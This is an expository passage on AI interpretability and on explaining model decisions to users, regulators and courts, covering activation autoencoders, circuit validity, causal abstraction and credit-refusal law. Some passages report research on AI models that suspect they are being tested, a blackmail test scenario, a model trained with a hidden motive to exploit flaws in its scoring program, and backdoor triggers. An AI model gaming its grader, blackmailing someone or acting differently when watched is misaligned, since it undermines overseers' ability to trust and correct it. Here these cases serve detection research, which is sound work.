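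- Deleting true claims from a description increased the squared error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to settle whether any one claim was true.

So the fraction explained rose, but the descriptions became no more truthful, at least about the text. They did become somewhat more informative, since accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a test of classifying texts from the descriptions alone.

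The summaries that the verbaliser was first trained to imitate may have contributed to its false claims. They were one language model's guesses about another's internal states, based on the text and not on the second model's activations. Where the verbaliser can't decode something from the activations, it may still fill the gap with what usually appears in similar texts.

A false quotation in a description is easy to catch by checking the original text. But people read activations to learn things that are not in the text, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, and nobody can look those up. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

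Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether signs of suspicion responded to changes that ought to affect them. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the signs became rarer or stayed the same in all 11 tests. When they strengthened a pattern of activation associated with being tested, the signs became more common. These results support comparisons between tests, but they don't show that 26% is the right figure.

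The method also missed suspicion that the model openly expressed. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion less often than Claude's own words did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion.

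Despite these errors, the descriptions can help an investigator. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. An AI investigator then looked for the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder, and in fewer than 3% with only other tools. The investigator could check a description by questioning the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, then looking for independent evidence.

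### How much of a model's state fits into words

Researchers have begun to measure how much of an activation in a language model can be put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they identified the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that each pattern would reflect the model's general tendency to write the token, not the pattern's use in one sentence.

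At a typical point in the middle layers, about 25 of these word patterns were active. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random patterns would explain.

This small part has a large influence on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the pattern for that word was strongly active, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the variance.

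The model also uses word patterns when it reasons without writing the steps down. When it had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Other tasks hardly depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

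In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no pattern for a number was active. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number patterns appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping those patterns for ones in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

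The 10% figure probably understates what words can express, because the method covers only concepts that have a single token. An autoencoder's score of 0.6 to 0.8 is much higher, but it measures something different, because the descriptions run to hundreds of tokens and the reconstructor processes them with most of the layers of a language model. From the words "a recipe in Spanish", the reconstructor might restore patterns for Spanish grammar that the description never mentions. A person who reads the same words does not learn what those patterns are or how the model uses them.

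Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that an autoencoder can describe what an activation contains but not the algorithm that produced it. They add that some information may be impossible to put into words this way. For example, a model trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears might be unable to name the phrase, even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

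## What must an account show to count as valid?

A description of an activation can get a good reconstruction score and still be false. Claims to have found a circuit or an algorithm inside a model carry the same risk, so researchers compare the account with the model part by part. These tests are stricter, but false accounts can still pass them.

### Three criteria for a circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task that Munigety later used, in which the model must complete a sentence about two people with the indirect object, the name that has appeared only once. Their account covers 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some of these heads suppress the repeated name, and others copy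 the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

They measured performance by F, the average amount by which the right name outscored the wrong one. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages. In the criteria below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K disabled:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
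- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's parts.
- **Minimality:** for each part v, there is some set K for which disabling v as well as K changes the circuit's F a lot.

Suppose a head P copies the right name, and a backup head Q does nothing unless P is disabled. A circuit containing only P is faithful, because F is 3 for both the circuit and the model. But disabling P leaves the model's F at 3, because Q takes over, while the circuit's F falls to 0. The circuit is therefore incomplete without Q. Q also passes the minimality test, because disabling it after P lowers F from 3 to 0, even though disabling it alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found backup heads like this in GPT-2 small.

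The first criterion tests only behavioural faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that an account cannot always meet all three criteria at once. A "circuit" that included the entire model would be perfectly faithful and complete but would explain nothing.

F was 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit kept about 87% of that. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets and found some for which the circuit and the model differed widely. They concluded that the criteria supported their account but also showed gaps in it.

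A faithful circuit should make the same mistakes as the model, but the two could have the same average F and still fail on different sentences. There are plenty of mistakes to compare, since *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task as 79.7%.

A faithfulness score such as 87% also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model, so it doesn't measure the circuit alone. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with the same structure but different names, so the disabled heads could still supply information about the structure. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues tested this circuit and others, and found that seemingly minor changes in method greatly affected the scores.

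In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on new kinds of sentence. In some of them both names appeared twice, so an algorithm that eliminates the repeated name should fail. The model still did well, using all the same heads with some extra connections between them. This result supported the circuit but contradicted the description of what it does. Claudia Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests the same year. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models, including the one Nainani and colleagues tested, met the criteria to varying degrees.

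### An equality network worked by hand

The circuit criteria show which parts matter, but not what they compute. To test a claim about an algorithm, researchers use causal abstraction, a relation in which the algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

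L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's terms. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A pair of circles and a pair of squares get "yes", as do a circle with a square and a star with a cross. A pair of circles and a star with a cross get "no". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

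The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The four nodes in its first layer are

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

H₁ + H₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, |x₁ − x₂|, or a for short. H₃ + H₄ is |x₃ − x₄|, or b. After one more layer, the network computes

output = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no". To translate the network into the algorithm, one reads B₁ as "H₁ and H₂ are equal" and B₂ as "H₃ and H₄ are equal".

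The table shows two ordinary runs and a swap, in which a researcher repeats run 1 but overwrites H₃ and H₄ with their values from run 2.

| | Inputs | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | a | b | Output | Network's answer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | mismatch, match: no |
| Run 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | mismatch, mismatch: yes |
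| Run 1 with H₃ and H₄ from run 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | mismatch, mismatch: yes |

In the swapped run, the network answers "yes" although the correct answer for its inputs is "no". The algorithm predicts this mistake, because changing B₂ from "match" to "mismatch" also makes it answer "yes". The output depends only on a and b, each of which can be 0 or 1, so checking four cases is enough to confirm the account for all 16 inputs and every swap of this kind.

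Swaps can rule out accounts that outputs alone can't. When every input is zero or one, comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would always give the same final answer. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both make all four first-layer nodes zero, and x₁ equals x₃ only in the first, so nothing in that layer could represent whether x₁ equals x₃.

The account stops working if the inputs can be any number. For (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are mismatched, so the algorithm answers "yes". The network has a = 200 and b = 1, and computes

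199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01

so it answers "no". The same thing happens whenever both pairs are mismatched and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Geiger and colleagues' claim is safe, because their algorithm accepts only zeros and ones. But the example shows why a claim that a network "computes equality" has to include a range.

### Accounts that disagree and still pass

In the hand-designed equality network, each of the algorithm's variables had its own pair of nodes. Trained networks are rarely arranged so neatly. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they could match the algorithm's variables to groups of nodes only after rotating the activations. For example, two nodes might hold p + q and p − q. Neither node alone gives p, but half their sum does. To raise p by 1 without changing q, a researcher adds 1 to both nodes.

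The difficulty is deciding how far researchers may recombine nodes before they look for the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the equality task. One of its nodes, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ therefore has no effect on the answer. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are the same. If "D₁ and D₂ are the same" counts as B₂, this circuit also implements the original algorithm.

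The two accounts are incompatible, because only the original algorithm's answer depends on comparing the first pair. Overwriting D₁ alone would reveal the difference, because the circuit's output would not change. The recombined account avoids this test by redefining "changing B₁" to include rewriting the rule for D₂ as well as overwriting D₁. A researcher who allowed only linear recombinations, such as the half-sum above, would reject this account, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ gives B₂.

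Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the intervention tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Some of this may be harmless, since a network can contain spare copies of a mechanism. It is more serious when different algorithms pass, because people who rely on them could expect different results from the same change to the network.

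Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*: if any mapping between network and algorithm is allowed, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random parameters, which can't do the indirect-object task. They still found mappings under which the models responded to swaps exactly as an algorithm for the task would. A complicated enough mapping can do the computation itself, so the match is weak evidence about how the network works.

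Philosophers had raised a similar worry about physical objects. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost anything could count as running a program if the mapping between the object's states and the program's states is loose enough. In 1996 David Chalmers answered that, to run a program, an object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter's theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the mapping is unrestricted.

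Most researchers allow only linear mappings. This is reasonable because each layer of a network begins by adding up weighted inputs and can easily use information stored in linear form. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, which isn't always true. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat sequences stored them in a form that no linear mapping could separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

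### Whether new cases can decide between accounts

Geiger and colleagues accept that a strange mapping can count as an implementation, but not that it explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs, so they seldom want an explanation that covers only one fixed list. If a child who has learned the equality task with shapes and faces is using the algorithm, she should also manage the task with arrows that point up or down. A mapping fitted to the old examples would give no reason to expect this.

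Some evidence supports this reply. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings to locate an algorithm's variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two others, and an altered version might give the prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Knowing whether the model applied the same algorithm to the new input helped to predict whether it would answer correctly.

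An account should have to predict what the model does in new cases, whether or not the model gets them right. For example, the network gives a wrong answer for (200, 0, 1, 0), which the formula with a and b predicts exactly and the equality algorithm does not. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit met this standard when it led them to expect errors on long lists.

Success on new cases doesn't prove that an account has the mechanism right, as the formula 9 − 5 × debt showed for the loan network. The choice of new cases also matters, because cases that suit one purpose may be useless for another. An auditor who wants to predict how the network will behave after the lender retrains it needs different tests from one who wants to predict its decisions on next week's applicants.

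### Four conditions and a list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the question of whether an explanation is valid from the question of how good it is. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities.
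- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist inside the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a step-by-step chain of causes, not just a correlation.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

Explaining the loan refusal by the applicant's tenancy fails the second condition, and the formula 9 − 5 × debt fails the third. But the conditions define one kind of explanation and exclude others that people may reasonably want. The theorem about approval rates in two groups of borrowers also fails the third condition, but it answers a regulator's question about why no lender has equalised those rates.

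Many explanations can be valid, as the dispute over card-shuffling networks showed. To choose between them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several philosophers, including Thomas Kuhn and Hempel, and from the physicist David Deutsch. The main ones have formulas, in which E is the explanation and P means probability:

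| Virtue | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x_T given E) | how probable E makes the data it was fitted to |
| Fruitfulness | P(x_I given E) | how probable E makes data that came later |
| Simplicity | number of entities, length in bits, or length of the shortest program that produces E | lower is better |
| Being hard to vary | E is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity | no small edit improves the balance |

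The last of these is Deutsch's idea. It penalises explanations that people can easily patch when they turn out to be wrong. Take the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment", which agreed with the loan network on 96 of 100 applicants. If the rule gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.96, its log accuracy in bits is

96 × log₂(0.96) + 4 × log₂(0.04) ≈ −24.2

If the rule takes 10 bits to write down, its total is −34.2. Adding "and more than £15,000 of debt" might take another 12 bits, but the rule would then be right for all 100 applicants. With no accuracy lost, the total would rise to −22, so the original rule was easy to vary. Adding an exception for people called Smith would lower the total, because it would add bits without improving accuracy.

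The improved rule is still wrong about the network. All 100 applicants earned £30,000. The network approves someone with an income of £35,000, debts of £20,000 and one missed payment, but the rule would refuse them. So an explanation can be hard to vary relative to the data at hand and still fail on the next applicant. Whether an edit is small also depends on the explanation's language, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say which language to use.

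Some virtues conflict. More detail usually makes an explanation more accurate but less simple, the same trade-off as in compact proofs. An explanation can also become more accurate on old data by fitting accidental features of that data, which makes it less fruitful.

Different measures of simplicity can favour different explanations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. An activation described by eight features from the small dictionary therefore takes about 80 bits, and one described by five features from the large dictionary takes about 100, leaving aside how strongly each feature is active. The second description is simpler if we count features, but the first is simpler if we count bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer bits, partly because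 counting features encourages researchers to keep enlarging the dictionary, but they regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They rate compact proofs higher overall than research on circuits, which does well on accuracy but badly on fruitfulness and on unification (the ability to connect different observations) because most papers study one task at a time.

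The virtues are useful for comparing accounts, but they are weaker evidence of truth than the formulas suggest. Descartes's theory of vortices would have scored well on unification, but the vortices did not exist. A trained network also need not be simple. If it has memorised part of its data, the simplest account of its behaviour on that part will be false.

### An audit of what researchers claim

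Researchers can run a sound test and then claim more than it showed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, these would be:

1. **Association:** does a pattern of activation occur when the model refuses?
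2. **Intervention:** does changing the pattern make the model refuse more or less often?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular request, would the model have refused if the pattern had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. A classifier that predicts refusals from activations shows only an association, because something else may cause both. Disabling a circuit is an intervention, but calling it "the circuit" suggests that there is no other, which the experiment did not test.

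Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of the claims used language that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Most were one level too high, and 12.4% were two levels too high. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%. When the researchers excused wording that might be mere convention, such as "the circuit", the overall figure fell to 47.0%.

These figures are uncertain because language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main assessment with some human oversight, and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims separately. Agreement on the level of a claim's wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 rated only 42% as overstated when it worked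 from a fixed prompt.

The rating rules are also open to question. The audit placed the word "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The raters also ignored hedges such as "may". The researchers warn that their figures measure how a reader might misunderstand the wording and are not evidence that the findings are unreliable. The audit does support the modest conclusion that readers should check what an experiment changed before accepting a verb like "encodes" or "controls".

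### Proofs about a single output

Formal explanations of single outputs avoid some of these problems, because each comes with a proof of an exact claim. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them guarantees that the model's classification stays the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range. The set is minimal if removing any one input from it breaks the guarantee.

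For the refused loan applicant, suppose that income and debt may each change by up to £1,500, and missed payments may take any value. Fixing her debt and missed payment is sufficient to guarantee refusal, because her income could rise to at most £31,500, which would only raise her score from −1 to −0.7. Fixing her income and missed payment is also sufficient, because reducing her debt to £18,500 would only raise the score to −0.25. Fixing only the missed payment is not sufficient, because changing both income and debt could raise the score to 0.05, an approval. Fixing only income and debt is not sufficient either, because she would get the loan if she had no missed payments.

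The refusal therefore has two minimal explanations, "debt and missed payment" and "income and missed payment", each with a proof. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME* that two inputs can each be irrelevant alone but matter together. The usual method starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping each free if the guarantee still holds. The explanation the applicant receives therefore depends on whether the program tries income or debt first.

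The range of changes covered matters as much as the order. The explanation "income and missed payment" comes with a proof that changing her debt by up to £1,500 makes no difference on its own, but paying off £2,000 would get her the loan. She could easily read the proof as advice to ignore her debt, which is the only figure she can change.

A program can check a guarantee without trying every possible input by calculating the range in which each class's score must lie. In Bassan and colleagues' example, a small network has three inputs and two classes. With the second and third inputs fixed and the first free to vary between 0 and 1, the score for class 1 must lie between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first input between 0 and 1.

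These calculations become very slow for larger networks. Bassan and colleagues therefore merge nodes that behave alike, and widen the ranges to allow for the error this introduces. Any guarantee that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, either the explanation is insufficient or the merging was too crude, so the program splits some of the nodes and repeats the check. This reduced the average time per traffic sign image from about six and a half hours to just under three.

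Explanations proven to be sufficient are a clear improvement on those only claimed to be. Bassan and colleagues checked two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient inputs by testing random samples. At most 25% of the methods' explanations were sufficient on any of the three sets of images, and on one set SIS never found a sufficient explanation. In the insufficient cases, the sampling had missed some change to the remaining inputs that would have altered the classification.

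But the proofs do not make an explanation easy to understand. Boumazouza and colleagues found smaller explanations in most of their tests by letting many inputs vary at once and accounting for their combined effect. For one network that reads handwritten digits, their method took 34 seconds per image and reduced the average explanation from about 160 of the 784 pixels to 114. An explanation made of more than 100 scattered pixels is still hard to understand, and the proof covers only changes of up to 5% in the brightness of each pixel outside it.

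The proofs also don't describe how the network works. "Debt and missed payment" doesn't include A or B, and a network with a different mechanism could have exactly the same sufficient sets. Unlike a compact proof, a sufficient explanation doesn't require an account of the mechanism. An engineer could learn from it which inputs guaranteed the output, but not which node to repair.

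## Whom must an explanation satisfy?

A lender could give a refused loan applicant an exact proof that changing only her debt, by up to £1,500, would not change the decision, but she needs to know that paying off £2,000 would get her the loan. A regulator needs an explanation that shows whether the lender broke the law, a doctor needs one that helps her decide whether to follow a model's advice, and an engineer needs one that shows which part of the model to repair.

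### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

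An Austrian court appointed an expert to advise it on what else the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

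The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement (paragraph 59). The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough (paragraph 62). A company can't avoid explaining a decision on the grounds that the process is too complex.

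The judges reasoned from what CK would do with the explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" also mean that a plausible explanation is not enough.

The lender could probably comply by telling the loan applicant that it would have approved her with £18,000 of debt, or with no missed payments. She could understand this at once and check her payment record, but she could not check whether the lender's statement was true. The expert's list was meant to make that check possible. The Austrian court had worried that companies could give false information if customers could not check it, but the ruling does not say that the customer must be able to verify the explanation herself.

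Authorities and courts can do some of this checking. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore need the formula, even though it would not be a sufficient answer to CK.

### The newer right in the AI Act

The right in CK's case covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, if the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories, which include creditworthiness assessments. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system, such as a bank, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

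The start date of this right is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the rules for classifying and controlling most high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so people have formally had the right since August 2026.

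The right may not be much use yet. A customer can invoke it only when a high-risk system is involved, and the rules that define one don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also kept an exemption for most systems already in use when those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that kept its old system might therefore never have to comply with Article 86, although the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals. A court might read the text differently.

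### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. A lender now has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either list the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days (Cohen, *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*).

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the main limits on what lenders may write. It isn't enough to tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

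The reasons a lender gives must be the real ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to someone with a good income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. According to the column, the bank could not give "insufficient income" as the reason, because the applicant's income was sufficient. The official commentary on the rule also requires a lender to name the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example.

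For the loan applicant, such a letter might list "amount of debt" and "missed payment". Both reasons are faithful, but she would not learn that she would have been approved with only one of them, or that she was only £2,000 over the limit. The commentary also allows lenders to choose the principal reasons in different ways, such as by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. As with SHAP's reference score, the choice can change which reason comes first.

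The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. It withdrew both statements in May 2025, together with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB did not dispute the content of the documents in that notice, and the duty to give specific reasons remained because it comes from the law and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. A revision that took effect in July 2026 changed other parts of the regulation.

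Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions about them. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks must also show a refused customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes. That will help someone with a wrong entry in her payment record, but a customer whose data is correct will still need to know how the bank used that data.

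### What people choose as an explanation

The European judges' preference for short explanations about what would have changed the result fits psychological research on explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they select one or two causes from many. They tend to choose causes that are unusual or that someone could have controlled. They usually find a cause more satisfying than a probability, and when they explain something, they adapt the explanation to what the listener already knows.

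Miller's findings suggest that the applicant would probably accept the missed payment as the reason she was refused the loan, because most people pay on time and she could have done the same. She might find her income a less natural reason, although she would also have got the loan if she had earned £35,000.

These preferences are a guide to presenting an explanation, but the factors that determine a network's decision need not match them. If the network gave most weight to something ordinary, such as the applicant's age, a person summarising the decision might leave that out as unremarkable. The summary would be easy to accept but would omit the main cause.

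### Explanations that raise trust

People can even be satisfied by an explanation that contains no information. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a university photocopier. The requester gave a real reason, an empty one or none. The table shows how many of the 120 people agreed.

| Request | No reason | "Because I have to make copies" | "Because I'm in a rush" |
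|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a larger one. People may therefore examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, as with a loan.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. They split 30 people into three groups and showed them an app that recommended food. One group saw real explanations of the recommendations, another saw empty ones, and the third saw none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With such small groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it shows why a high trust rating is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

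Trust ratings matter to a company that wants people to use its product. The physicians surveyed in 1980 wanted explanations, and the researchers recommended making them persuasive. But a doctor who trusts a wrong recommendation more because of its explanation is worse off than one who received no explanation.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

To find out whether explanations help people decide, researchers have to compare the decisions with the right answers. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in experiments with 3,800 participants in total, published in 2021. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

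People who saw the calculation with two facts better predicted what the model would do, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, such as a price that was much too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In a further experiment, drawing people's attention to the unusual features reduced the problem.

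The people who saw the calculation understood the model better by Woodward's account of explanation, since they could say what it would do with different inputs. The experiment shows that this kind of understanding doesn't automatically help people judge when the model is wrong, because they also need to know something about apartments to do that.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked in 2021 whether people and an AI together could do better than either alone. About 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people were. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

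A calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they get 72 + 10 = 82 questions right. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. They still get 76 + 6 = 82 right, although they agree with the AI more often and may feel more confident.

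Newer experiments have found the same problem with language models. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model to factual questions. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, even when those answers were wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Also in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate.

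*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested explanations of a model's internal workings. Its web application shows attribution maps, circuit graphs and other analyses of a language model, and a second model describes each picture in words. Eighteen computer science students used it for about an hour, rated it and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Novices got 95% right and experts 100%, and scores did not correlate significantly with experience with language models.

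Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the descriptions helped novices catch up. But almost all the answers were right, so a real difference in understanding would have been hard to detect, especially with 18 people. The students also did not have to decide anything about the model, such as whether to trust its next answer.

An automatic check compared the application's descriptions with the underlying analyses and confirmed 59 of 68 claims about one kind of attribution map, and 120 of 125 about individual features in a circuit. A claim that passes this check can still be wrong about the language model, because the map or circuit may itself be unfaithful to the model. Students who scored well had understood the descriptions, which is only part of understanding the model.

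Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in five experiments with 731 people, most of which involved finding the way out of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued the same year that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they don't help people verify the answer.

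This helps explain why a reconstructed explanation could be useful to a doctor who consulted an expert system, since it gave the doctor an argument to check. A list of the inputs that influenced a prediction usually doesn't provide such an argument. For example, a house buyer who learns that a model relied on the number of bathrooms can't tell from that whether the predicted price is right.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

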